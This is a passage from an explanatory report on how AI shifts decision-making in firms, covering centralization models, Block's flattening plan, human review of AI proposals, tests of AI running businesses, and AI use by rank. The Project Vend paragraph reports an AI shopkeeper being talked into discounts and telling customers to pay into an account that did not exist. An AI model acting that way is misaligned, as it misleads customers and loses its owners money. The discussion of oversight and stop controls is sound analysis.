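For ten cafés with α = 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.24. A headquarters that can process only two cafés needs a coordination gain above 6.2, which few businesses could offer. The threshold falls to about 2.5 if headquarters can process five cafés, and to about 1.24 if it can process all ten. AI raises K because a model can read far more of a firm's records at once than a person can, and can look up the rest as needed. But if the chain expands to twenty cafés while headquarters can still process only ten, the threshold goes back up to about 2.4.

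### From owning to deciding

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not show that a firm should leave decisions to its managers. For example, two cafés with λ = 1.5 and α = 0.2 miss the threshold of 1.6, but central ownership could still be better if headquarters' own effort matters much more than the managers'.

The model also compares who owns the assets, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig infer from this who makes the decisions, but the owner and the decision-maker are often different. Starbucks owns many of its stores and still chose to leave staffing to store managers and their district managers. A franchisee may own the ovens while the chain sets the menu in its manual. In either kind of business, AI could greatly change who makes decisions without changing who owns the assets.

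This gap affects the numbers as well. In the model, if headquarters owns ten cafés and can process only two, the managers of the other eight gain nothing from an arrangement with headquarters alone. A real chain would tell those eight to carry on as before. If the same calculation allows for that, the condition becomes

λ > 1 + (N/K)·α(N + 1)/(N − 1),

and the threshold at K = 2 drops from 6.2 to about 2.2. At K = 10 it is still 1.24. More processing power continues to favor the center, but much less dramatically than in the published version.

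In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the parties also choose the ownership arrangement together, so they pick the most productive one. Real headquarters can centralize on their own, and executives may want control even where it costs the firm money. Fair Observer's *The Impact of Automation on Corporate Decision-Making* (2024) summarizes a model by Mustafa Dogan, Alexandre Jacquillat and Pinar Yildirim that comes closer to this situation. In it, top executives depend on middle managers who know more than they do and have interests of their own. Executives depend on these managers most in uncertain divisions, such as those developing new products. A centralized firm therefore prefers to automate those divisions, so that its executives don't have to rely on what the managers tell them. A decentralized firm does better to automate its stable, established business, because this protects that business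 from biased decisions by managers elsewhere in the firm.

In the model by Dogan and his co-authors, both kinds of firm centralize more as automation becomes more plentiful, because operations vary less and fewer decisions need a local manager. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, by contrast, central decisions improve because headquarters learns what local managers know. What managers tell executives also becomes less informative in Dogan's model as firms automate more of the uncertain work, so an executive could end up making more of the decisions while knowing less about each. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she would have gained formal authority, and whether she had gained real authority would depend on how good the automated system was.

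### Technology that moves decisions down

Easier communication and easier access to information have opposite effects on who makes decisions, according to research by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2014) described in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*. Companies that used communication technology, such as internal networks, tended to give their workers less autonomy. When asking the boss is easy, workers ask more often, and the boss decides. Companies that used information technology, such as planning software and computer-aided design, gave workers more autonomy. Workers who can look something up have less need to ask. Plant managers at these companies also had more people reporting to them.

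One AI system can both answer workers' questions and send information to headquarters. Starbucks' assistant for baristas, for example, can tell them how to fix a machine so they don't have to ask a manager. If such an assistant also reported every question and repair to headquarters, a regional office could start issuing instructions about repairs.

Software for coordinating teamwork seems to have moved decisions down from managers to other employees. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies* followed 3,017 US public companies from 2010 to 2019, using more than 26 million job ads and 20 million online profiles. It compared changes at companies that adopted tools such as Jira and Smartsheet, which let team members share plans and see each other's progress, with changes at companies that did not. After adoption, the share of employees who were managers fell by 3.2%. In a company with 200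 managers among 1,000 employees, that would mean about six fewer managers. Adopters' job ads for non-managers also used 5% to 7% more wording about skills for decentralized work, such as deciding independently and settling matters with colleagues.

The job ads matter because the number of managers alone does not show who makes decisions. Still, an ad shows what a company wants from applicants, not what it lets them decide once hired. The study also ended before generative AI, and its researchers chose these tools because they mainly reduce workers' need for supervision. An AI system that scores each worker's output for a manager could have the opposite effect.

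### Mrs. Fields and Walmart

The clearest cases of decisions moving up to headquarters come from retail, and they predate machine learning in shops. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields ran its stores with an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people who know the business. It forecast customer traffic and told each store when to mix dough, when to bake, which cookies to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples, and the manager's job was to carry out this plan. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, explained the purpose: "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

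Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, by satellite in 1987, so the head office could see each item's sales as they happened. In 1991, it added Retail Link, a system that generated each store's replenishment orders and shared sales data with suppliers. Category managers at headquarters decided what every store would stock and how much, and negotiated with manufacturers.

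Both accounts come from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, and both fit their theory. Walmart gained a lot from coordination because one buyer for thousands of stores gets better prices than a store manager could, and the satellite network gave that buyer the local sales figures. Walmart centralized decisions about stock, where store managers' knowledge was easy to record at the till. Mrs. Fields went further and centralized decisions made during a shift, such as when to bake the next batch. It relied on rules set in advance, so a manager who saw a school party coming in might have made a better decision without them.

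Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite broader evidence on firm size. The four largest US retailers' market share grew from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses fell from about half of retail sales and employment to about a third. Research also links heavy investment in information technology to larger firms and more concentrated industries. When a chain replaces an independent shop, decisions the owner used to make move to a head office. But concentration figures don't measure who makes decisions inside the chain, and a large company may give its store managers plenty of freedom. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say researchers still need to test whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralize decisions.

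### What keeps decisions local

Some knowledge is hard to record. A store manager can hear from a regular customer's tone that something is wrong, and no sales record contains that. The Starbucks inventory app had trouble even counting bottles on a shelf. Local knowledge also goes out of date, so somebody has to keep learning about the neighborhood after headquarters has recorded what the manager knew last year. A manager who no longer decides anything has less reason to keep learning. If she suspects the system will make her dispensable, she also has a reason to keep what she learns to herself.

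Rare cases are a related difficulty. A system trained on past sales has data on hundreds of rainy Mondays and perhaps none on a burst water main outside the door. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to get better at unusual situations, so that local judgment matters for a shrinking share of the economy. They may well be right, but a small share of decisions can carry a large share of the risk, as they note about radiology, where safety-critical errors matter most in the rare cases. A firm that centralizes all routine decisions would still want someone on site with enough practice to act when the routine fails.

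Delay seems the weakest of these forces for ordinary companies. It matters for high-speed trading, for combat drones and for Mars rovers, which cannot wait for instructions from Earth. A coffee chain loses nothing by getting its prices from a server across the country.

Law can block centralization even where it would be profitable. Privacy rules may stop a company from pooling its customers' data, and licensing rules may require a pilot, a physician or an engineer to make certain decisions. But a rule that requires a human decision does not always keep that decision local. If the law requires only that a person approve each loan, a bank can put all the approvers at headquarters. Local control is most likely to last where the rule requires the licensed person to be on site, as with a pilot in the cockpit.

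In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb disputes their starting point. He points out that in a franchise, much of the knowledge that is hard to write down sits at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work is often already in the franchise manual. AI could therefore give a restaurant owner the good demand forecasts and inventory planning that only headquarters used to have, and the owner might then no longer need the chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation task as teams without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow out from headquarters, but expect the center to keep its advantage where the gain from coordination is large and local autonomy is small.

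Goldfarb's scenario depends on capable systems being widely available, and he sees no specific reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper to expect otherwise. His examples of the result are marketplaces such as Amazon's and Shopify, where thousands of small sellers use sophisticated tools to make their own business decisions. These sellers have more freedom than a Walmart store manager, but they still depend on a company that sets the fees and the terms of access. His argument largely leaves out this kind of central control. His case is also stronger for franchisees, who own a business they could take elsewhere, than for salaried managers. A district manager at a company-owned chain has only the decision rights that headquarters gives her, even if she learns everything headquarters knows.

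### Block's plan to replace hierarchy

Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia and a Block board member, published the essay *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* in March 2026. They argue that companies have layers of managers because information has to travel and one leader can manage only three to eight people, and that AI can now carry the information instead. Their argument goes well beyond moving decisions between layers. The essay came out weeks after Block cut 40% of its staff, and Munis (2026) read it as a forecast of middle management's "complete extinction".

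Block's employees work remotely, so their messages, code, plans and decisions already exist as data. AI would use this data to maintain a "world model", a constantly updated picture of what the company is doing, what is stuck and where the money goes. Anyone could consult it without going through a manager. A second model would represent customers through their payments. In one example from the essay, the system detects that a restaurant is about to run short of cash, puts together a short-term loan that no product manager designed, and offers it before the owner has thought of borrowing.

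The plan has three roles for people. Specialists build and operate the systems. "Directly responsible individuals" each take on a problem for perhaps 90 days, such as merchants leaving Block in one part of the market, and have authority to draw on other teams. Player-coaches do the same kind of work as their colleagues and help them improve. People also keep authority over ethical decisions, novel situations and choices where a mistake could destroy the company.

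All this applies codification and greater processing capacity to office work, and it is a plausible account of how information could travel. But managers also decide between people who want different things. Suppose two of the responsible individuals want the same lending engineers next month. One project would attract thousands of small merchants who bring in little profit at first, and the other would earn more from merchants Block already has. The world model may predict the results of both very well, but it can rank them only if somebody has decided how much growth is worth compared with profit. Whoever makes that decision settles this dispute and many others in advance, without hearing about them.

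In Sequoia's interview *Jack Dorsey*, the host Brian Halligan suggested that AI would make most of the decisions in a company like Block, but Dorsey and Botha both disagreed. Botha said that the management team or "inner core" helps set the framework, including the objective function, which is the quantity the system tries to maximize. He mentioned growth, gross profit per employee and a customer satisfaction score, probably in some combination. Dorsey said that customers would ideally make most of the decisions through what they ask for, but that the company would judge whether their requests fit what it wants to be. The company would therefore keep the right to decide, with customers influencing its choices.

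Dorsey said there were at most about five people between him and any employee, and that he wanted two or three by the end of the year. Ideally, all 6,000 employees would report to him. A 40-hour week would give him 24 seconds for each employee, so real authority would shift to them unless the system supervised them for him. Dorsey seems to expect the system to do this. He said that delegating too much was probably his worst mistake, and that things are very different once the entire company is "legible".

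Employees may gain from the plan too. A specialist who can see the whole company's priorities can act without waiting for permission, much as workers with better information did in the research by Bloom and his co-authors. She could choose how to pursue the company's goals, but not set them. Under the plan, staff have access to the world model, but the essay describes no way for them to change what the company optimizes for or to appeal when the system's priorities go against them. In an ordinary hierarchy, a middle manager who thinks a target is foolish can at least object to it or quietly soften it before passing it on. Removing middle managers removes some of this resistance along with some distortion.

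Dorsey and Botha concede that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the plan will probably break. There are no results yet to judge it by. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, was saying that AI agents had begun to appear on companies' organization charts. An agent on a chart normally reports to somebody, so adding agents would extend the hierarchy rather than replace it.

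## When firms let AI decide, and whether it can do executives' work

A firm can let an AI agent make a decision or only advise the person who makes it. Athey and colleagues adapted Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to find out when each arrangement is better for the firm. In their version, a firm has to make a choice, such as whom to hire, and can give the final say to a human employee or to an AI. The AI picks what is best for the firm whenever it can work out what that is. The employee has her own preferences and learns nothing without effort.

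### Why a firm may leave the decision with a person

A hiring manager may notice things about an applicant that no résumé contains, but she may also discriminate. Count the best hire for the firm as 1. Her favorite applicant is worth α to the firm. The AI's choice is worth β to her, if her own favorite counts as 1. The AI finds its choice with probability E, and she finds hers with probability e. Whoever has the final say follows their own choice if they have found one and otherwise accepts the other's. On average, the firm gets

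e·α + (1 − e)·E if she decides, and

E + (1 − E)·e·α if the AI decides.

If she worked equally hard either way, putting the AI in charge could only help the firm, because the AI's choice is better for the firm whenever both find one. But when the AI has the final say, her effort matters only if the AI finds nothing, so she is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". She has more reason to work when she has the final say, because effort also lets her replace the AI's choice with one she prefers. If effort e lowers her payoff by e²/2, she chooses e = 1 − E under the AI and e = 1 − βE when she decides herself.

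Suppose her choices serve the firm well (α = 0.9) and she dislikes the AI's (β = 0.2). The firm then gets:

| How often the AI finds an answer (E) | If she decides | If the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 20% | 0.872 | 0.776 |
| 50% | 0.860 | 0.725 |
| 95% | 0.910 | 0.952 |

When the AI finds an answer 50% of the time, the firm should leave the decision with her, because she learns with probability 0.9 when she is in charge and only 0.5 when she is not. A better AI can also leave the firm worse off. With her in charge, the firm's result in the table falls as the AI improves from 20% to 50%, because she leaves more of the work to it. Her choices are worth 0.9 to the firm, while the AI's are worth 0.5 on average because it often finds nothing. With these numbers, the firm does best without any AI until the AI finds an answer about 89% of the time, and after that it should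 put the AI in charge.

But if the manager serves the firm badly, as with α = 0.5, the firm should let even an AI that finds an answer half the time decide. The firm gets 0.625 if the AI decides and 0.5 if the manager does.

Athey and colleagues describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose suggestions the employee dislikes so much that she works harder to avoid them. A firm seems unlikely to buy software to motivate employees this way, and the model leaves out simpler remedies, such as a bonus for good hires. The model also assumes that the AI's objective matches the firm's, although Athey and colleagues acknowledge that giving an AI the right objective is difficult.

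Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's prediction added almost no benefit. Under a rule like this, a firm never has to hand over a whole decision right. The AI might decide 40 of every 100 applications this year and 80 next year under the same written policy.

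### Who should decide last

Firms often have the AI propose and a person approve. Zhong (2025), in *Optimal Integration*, concludes that when every layer of review can both correct errors and introduce new ones, the layer with the best ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced should make the final decision.

Suppose 20 of 100 loan decisions are wrong, and a loan officer and an AI review them in turn. The officer corrects 60% of the wrong decisions she sees but wrongly changes 10% of the right ones, a ratio of 6. The AI corrects 40% but wrongly changes 2%, a ratio of 20. If the officer reviews last, about 14 decisions end up wrong, compared with about 11 if the AI does. The officer is better at catching errors, but when she reviews last, the errors she adds are not corrected.

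Zhong finds that AI's generative abilities make it more likely that the AI should act last, although any fact it made up at that stage would go straight into the final decision. Firms that want a person to answer for each decision must therefore either put the person last and accept more errors, or put the AI last and have the person sign a result she no longer checks.

### Messy jobs and the autonomy threshold

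Both models assume a firm can take a decision out of one job and give it to somebody else. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) studies what happens when separating tasks is costly. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks. If the bundle is weak, the firm can cheaply separate a task and give it to AI, and the job shrinks. If the bundle is strong, the person keeps the task and AI helps with it.

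Suppose an AI answers 100 calls at a help desk. It finishes 70 of them, saving staff five minutes on each, or 350 minutes in all. The other 30 are too complicated and go to a person, and each handover adds 12 minutes, or 360 in all. The firm is slightly better off leaving every call to its staff, even though the AI can handle most of them. If each handover added only six minutes, the firm would give the calls to the AI. In *The task is not the job*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Continent, Garicano reports that a customer service company in Hangzhou still needs human agents after two years with a specialized AI. A senior manager there said that constant switching between AI and people would cost too much.

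The autonomy threshold is the level of AI capability above which an AI working alone does a task better than a human. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) compares AI below the threshold to cruise control, which helps a driver, and AI above it to a self-driving car, which replaces one. The threshold is higher for messier jobs, which bundle many tasks and depend on relationships. Garicano's example in Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person* is a head of engineering at a factory, who has to choose machines and staff, decide where the machines go, and persuade workers and superiors to accept the plan. He adds that firms and governments influence the threshold too, since they can block a technology that works.

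The messiness of work protects some people in a firm from automation more than others. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that bundling tasks can preserve a top job while eliminating the role of the less expert workers who used to do the automated task. For example, a law partner could keep her client and use AI for the research an associate once did.

Besides his bundling argument about managers, Garicano argues that AI cannot hold the right to settle questions that contracts leave open, because nobody can sue it, fire it or usefully blame it when things go wrong. He adds that people keep information from those they don't trust, and accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the process seems fair. He grants that AI could in principle gain this authority, but says the courts, registries and licenses that support human managers took centuries to build.

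These are good reasons for a firm to keep a person in the post, but they are weaker evidence that the person will make the decisions. A manager can do exactly what the AI proposed and still take the blame for the choice and lend it legitimacy.

### How a signature becomes a formality

Few firms say they have given AI the right to decide. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries in spring 2025. Ten percent agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority in their organizations, and 35% expected them to have it in three years. Among organizations that already used AI agents extensively, 54% reported investing in systems where the AI makes and carries out decisions, and 79% in AI that gives insights to a human decision-maker. Organizations that invest in these systems may not yet use them. Boston Consulting Group, which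 advises companies on AI, sponsored the study.

The 10% figure may still understate how much AI decides in practice, because respondents probably had formal authority in mind. Real authority can pass to an AI even when a person still has to approve its decisions.

A manager who has to approve 400 proposals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Naito argues that once AI produces more than people can process, their oversight becomes nominal, although they remain legally liable. The manager could review only the doubtful cases, but someone has to identify them first. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a person who makes the final decision but must spend resources to review a case properly. The AI's advice helps determine which cases she reviews. In the model, the company that provides the AI does best by tailoring the advice to that choice,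 so it may send her the same message about quite different cases, and she won't correct mistakes in cases she had no reason to review.

Speed adds to the pressure to let AI decide. If the AI does its part in a minute, an approval that takes a day is a bottleneck, and Ransbotham and colleagues found that organizations want to avoid such bottlenecks. One executive told them about taking people "out of the loop" for some low-risk uses. This is sensible if those uses really are low-risk, because it saves reviewers' attention for decisions that need it.

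Reviewers also need enough skill to see that a proposal is wrong. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. One physician said the tools had been too opaque to learn from during her training, so she learned to use them only after forming her own judgment in other ways. If firms hire fewer juniors, as those adopting generative AI have done, fewer people will get the chance to form that judgment before they have to approve an AI's work.

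The interviews also show that overruling AI is much harder in some workplaces than in others. Radiologists and other physicians could reject an AI suggestion as a normal part of their job. At banks, an automated system approved or refused each loan, and staff had to explain the result to the customer without being able to overrule it. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed these circumstances, but it gave them few ways to add the information. A recruiting director was formally free to depart from the AI's recommendation but said that, in practice, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

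The study included only 16 people, so it can't show how common each situation is. It shows that a right to overrule the system is of little use if people have to argue with colleagues to exercise it but can accept the system's decision without an argument. Workers without that right sometimes overruled the system anyway. A crew member at a multinational chain said staff followed the automated schedule for a while after each inspection and then went back to doing what they liked.

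Counting how often people overrule a system is therefore only a start. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests that companies keep a log of such cases, and mentions an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of repeat domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. That could mean that the system is usually right or that officers have stopped checking. A company could tell the difference by planting proposals it knows are bad and counting how many its reviewers catch.

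Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed a more limited form of control. He wants companies to treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He also wants an authorized person to always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task. This is easier to maintain than reviewing every proposal, since one person can watch many tasks and step in rarely, but that person still has to notice when something is wrong. If a retailer's purchasing, pricing and deliveries all run on one system, stopping it could also cost more than letting a doubtful decision through. The rule also gives considerable power to whoever chooses the authorized person.

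### Tests of AI in charge of a business

Researchers have tested whether AI can do a chief executive's job mostly by having it play games. Between February and July 2024, 344 people, including senior executives of a South Asian bank and students, played the chief executive of a car company in a simulation described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). Each round offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024). Players tried to raise the company's market value while avoiding dismissal by a virtual board for as long as possible. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, play the same game and compared its performance with that of the two best students and two executives.

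GPT-4o did better on most measures of performance, including profit and market share, but it handled sudden shocks badly. The virtual board also fired it sooner, according to TechSpot's *Experiment shows AI can perform CEO job better*, and survival was half of the goal. Four people are too few to represent executives in general, and one of the researchers founded the company that designed the game. GPT-4o is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, so newer models may not have its trouble with shocks. INSEAD's *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones* describes a similar exercise about boards, in which a group of AI agents made better decisions than human groups on the same business case.

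Chief executives also have to stay consistent over months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this by having AI models run a simulated vending machine over a long period. Each step was easy, but performance often got worse over the run. Some runs by the best models of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, beat the human baseline, though their results varied more than a person's would have. That variation matters to an owner as much as the average does. A manager who earns $1,000 every month may be a better choice than one who averages $1,200 but sometimes lets the business collapse.

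Later simulations are more demanding. *AutoVend* (2026), which has AI agents run several vending sites, lists others, including a supermarket, a cross-border online shop, a group of up to four online stores that share a warehouse, and a second version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year. Most score the AI by the business's financial results. That suits a test of shopkeeping, but these simulations leave out a large part of an executive's work, because the goal is fixed in advance and no departments compete for budget.

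AI has done worse with real customers than with simulated ones. In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs in 2025, the company's model Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and answered requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop did better in a later phase with newer models. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but the agent approved most requests for lenient treatment, and Anthropic concluded that it had been little help.

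Andon Labs' 2026 ventures, the Stockholm café and the San Francisco shop, gave AI agents a larger role. The café's losses are the best evidence so far that a current AI manager can run a business badly for months. They don't prove that AI caused the failure, because many new cafés lose money and there was no comparable café with a human manager. Neither venture tested an executive's job in a large company, which is less about ordering supplies than about decisions such as whether to build a factory or pay a dividend.

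### Why executives may be automated last

Executives' work may be the last to be automated because it is hard, because the law requires a person to do it, or because executives choose what their firms automate. Each reason leads to a different prediction about what will happen as AI improves.

If executives' work isn't automated because it is too difficult for AI, better AI will remove that obstacle. Estimates of the difficulty have changed a lot. *A.I. might have what it takes to replace the C-suite* (Colvin, 2023) reports that experts surveyed for the OECD before ChatGPT's release ranked top executives' jobs the second hardest to automate of 48 kinds. It also reports that a study after the release put chief executives in the top 12% of jobs that such technology could significantly change or eliminate. These results don't fully contradict each other, because AI can change much of a job without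 being able to do all of it.

Jourdan (2026), in *AI Automates Routine Management and Raises the Value of Leadership*, used 45 interviews with executives and AI specialists and ratings from seven AI systems to assess how exposed different executive tasks are to AI. Jourdan found that checking compliance, monitoring performance and scheduling were highly exposed, while strategy, crisis management and motivating people were much less so. This fits Garicano's account of messy work, but the evidence is weak because AI systems are poor judges of their own abilities, as Jourdan acknowledges, and executives have an interest in believing that machines can't do the tasks they keep.

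Surveys of executives' opinions are even less informative. In 2023, the online course provider edX reported that 47% of the executives it surveyed thought most or all of the chief executive's role should be automated or replaced by AI. Jourdan cites a 2024 survey in which 43% of 600 chief executives believed AI could replace the chief executive's job. Both surveys are old by the standards of AI, and edX had a commercial interest in the result because it sells courses to people worried about their skills. Respondents also didn't have to act on their answers, and neither survey shows that any firm automated the job.

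The law could keep executives in their posts even after AI can do the work better, but the protection it gives them is limited. The corporate governance lawyer Charles Elson told Colvin that US incorporation laws do not require a company to have a chief executive. For companies with publicly traded shares, however, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must sign a statement in the annual report that it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. A rule like this doesn't stop an AI from preparing the accounts, the forecasts and the strategy behind them.

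If executives' own choices are the obstacle to automating their work, neither better AI nor a change in the law will be enough, and somebody above them will have to act. One test is to compare hired chief executives with founders who own their whole firm, since these founders lack a hired executive's reason to protect the job. The founders should automate their own management tasks sooner than hired chief executives whose work is equally hard and whose legal duties are the same. No study cited here has made that comparison.

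Garicano recounts that Maor Shlomo built the software company Base44 without employees, had AI write 90% of the code that users see, and sold the firm to Wix for $80 million within months. Shlomo used AI in place of programmers, salespeople and a personnel department. He still decided what to build and when to sell, although no board or shareholder would have stopped him from delegating those decisions too. He may have kept them because AI could not yet make them well or because making them was the reason he wanted a company, and the data would have to separate these two explanations.

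## Who controls AI adoption and who receives the gains

Managers below the chief executive also have reason to keep AI away from their own jobs. A head of department with money for one AI project might be able to automate either much of her three analysts' work or the planning and reporting that fill her own week. She can take credit for the salary saved by replacing an analyst, but automating her own work saves a salary only if the firm eliminates her job. She will probably propose automating the analysts' work, and she may sincerely believe this is the better choice, because she sees the exceptions in her own job and the routine in theirs. Her boss could overrule her, but has the same reason to prefer automating subordinates' work.

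### Machine tools that left machinists out

After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to automate machine tools. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it could then repeat. In numerical control, programmers in an office turned the drawing of a part into instructions on tape, and the machinist loaded the tape and watched. The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that designs leaving more discretion to machinists were feasible, and that management chose numerical control because it moved control of the work from the shop floor to the office.

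Managers' desire for control was only one reason for developing numerically controlled machine tools. The US Air Force paid for much of the early work and wanted aircraft parts with shapes too complex for a machinist to cut by hand. Noble's argument about control is stronger for ordinary parts, because a machine could have recorded a machinist's movements while making them. Managers also did not get all the control they wanted, since someone still had to step in when a tool wore down or a tape contained an error.

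Keum and Wang (2026), in *Positional Technology*, apply Noble's argument to AI. They call AI a "positional technology", meaning that its effect on an employee depends on the employee's rank as well as on the tasks in the job. They give three reasons. First, senior people decide whether to buy a system, how to set it up and how far to use it. Second, AI is more likely to help senior people than to replace them, because they handle exceptions and coordination while juniors do more of the structured work, such as drafting and summarizing. Third, senior people tend to receive the gains. A law partner benefits if AI replaces an associate, which cuts costs, and also if it makes the associate faster, which raises output. The associate benefits only if AI helps with her own work and the firm shares the result. If AI lets her finish five days' work in four, the partner chooses whether to give her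 a raise, a free Friday or 25% more files.

### Twelve million employee reviews

Keum and Wang tested this using 12,092,382 reviews of 772,050 US firms from 2008 to 2026 on Glassdoor, a website where employees anonymously describe the pros and cons of working for their employer. To study AI, they counted how often each review since 2021 used any of 34 AI-related terms. They sorted reviewers into seven levels based on job titles and career data: entry, junior, associate, manager, director, executive and senior executive.

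The strictest comparison is between people in the same firm, year and occupation, such as a junior accountant and the chief accountant at one company in 2025. This removes differences in how much firms spend on AI. Each step up the hierarchy was associated with 0.5 to 2.6 more AI mentions per 1,000 reviews, compared with an average of 2.3 since 2021. The range is probably wide because the low estimate uses reviews from 2022 onwards, while the high one uses only reviews from 2025 and 2026, when people wrote about AI far more often. Without these controls, each step up was associated with 45% to 116% more mentions than average.

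Rank was a more robust predictor of mentions than occupation was. When Keum and Wang compared people within the same firm, the link between mentions and an occupation's exposure to AI shrank by more than three quarters, while the link between mentions and rank shrank by about half.

Senior reviewers also praised AI more. Within the same firm and year, and controlling for several job characteristics, each step up in seniority was associated with 0.41 more mentions of AI per 1,000 reviews among the pros (about 34% of the average) and 0.17 more among the cons (about 14%). Among reviewers who criticized AI, juniors wrote more about their careers and relationships at work, while senior people wrote more about strategy and technology.

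The gap is clearest in employer ratings. Among entry-level employees, each mention of AI was associated with a senior leadership rating about 0.28 points lower on a five-point scale. This difference shrinks by 0.076 points with each level of seniority and disappears at about director level. Ratings for pay and career opportunities follow a similar pattern. Staff below the executives also gave lower ratings for leadership and culture at firms whose executives had written more about AI in the previous three years.

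Other results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. After adjusting for the tone of the whole review, a step up the hierarchy lowered the negativity of sentences criticizing AI by only 0.6 points on a 100-point scale and made no significant difference to sentences praising it. The effect of rank also varies with the complexity of the review's language, which Keum and Wang use as a rough measure of the writer's cognitive capacity. They estimate that, for people in jobs with average educational requirements, a step up adds about 0.4 mentions per 1,000 reviews if the writing is of average complexity, 1.1 if it is well above average, and none if it is well below.

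Mentions of AI in reviews are an imperfect measure of how much reviewers use it. Somebody who uses a chatbot all day may find it too ordinary to write about, and even in 2026 fewer than 1% of reviews mentioned AI. Some of the sample reviews praise the AI products a company sells, which a director has more reason to discuss than a trainee. In one sample review, "AI" appears to be the employer's initials. People also choose whether to post a review. Keum and Wang found no shift in reviewers' seniority as AI spread, which makes it less likely that selection explains the results but doesn't rule it out. Former employees' reviews depart from the main pattern, with higher rank more closely associated with criticism of AI than with praise.

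Keum and Wang make no causal claim, and they cannot separate their three reasons. Executives may like AI because they control it, or because it helps more with the work they do. Senior people are also more inclined to praise outsourcing and older automation when they mention them. This could be because rank matters for any technology that replaces labor, or because senior people generally tend to speak well of management's decisions.

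### Who uses AI at work

Surveys usually find more AI use near the top of firms. Keum and Wang cite figures from a 2026 Census Bureau survey of 20.8% for executives and 9.9% for administrative workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) explains that the survey was sent to businesses. About 117,000 replied, roughly 10% of those asked. The figures therefore probably show the share of firms that reported use by their executives and by their administrative staff, not the share of each group that uses AI. Part of the gap may arise because whoever filled in the form knew more about the executives' habits, and because many small firms have an owner but no administrative staff.

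In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) uses Gallup's panel of more than 30,000 US employees. By early 2026, the percentage who reported using AI at least several times a week was in the low 40s among senior leaders and in the low 20s among employees who managed nobody.

Records of actual use show the opposite pattern. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations six months after they adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot sold to companies. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior employees, and marketing staff sent more than executives. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in wide use, but that would not obviously bias a comparison between ranks.

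| Source | What it measures | Senior people | Junior or other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census figures cited by Keum and Wang | Firms' reports of who uses AI | 20.8% (executives) | 9.9% (administrative workers) |
| Makridis | Employees who say they use AI several times a week | Low 40s, in percent | Low 20s, in percent |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages sent by active users | Fewer | Many more |
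| Keum and Wang | Mentions in employee reviews | More, especially praise | Fewer |

These results can all be true. Suppose 40 of 100 leaders use AI regularly and each sends 10 messages a week, while 20 of 100 juniors use it regularly and each sends 40. Twice as many leaders use AI regularly, but the juniors send 800 messages a week and the leaders send 400. The ChatGPT data also cover only organizations that paid for the product and exclude personal accounts.

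None of this shows who controls AI. A junior employee who sends an AI program 40 messages a week may be doing so because her boss expects it, and an executive who never opens the program can still decide to replace her with it. Surveys suggest executives misjudge how their staff feel about AI. In a Boston Consulting Group survey that Keum and Wang cite, 76% of executives believed employees were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of employees were.

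### How managers shape adoption by their staff

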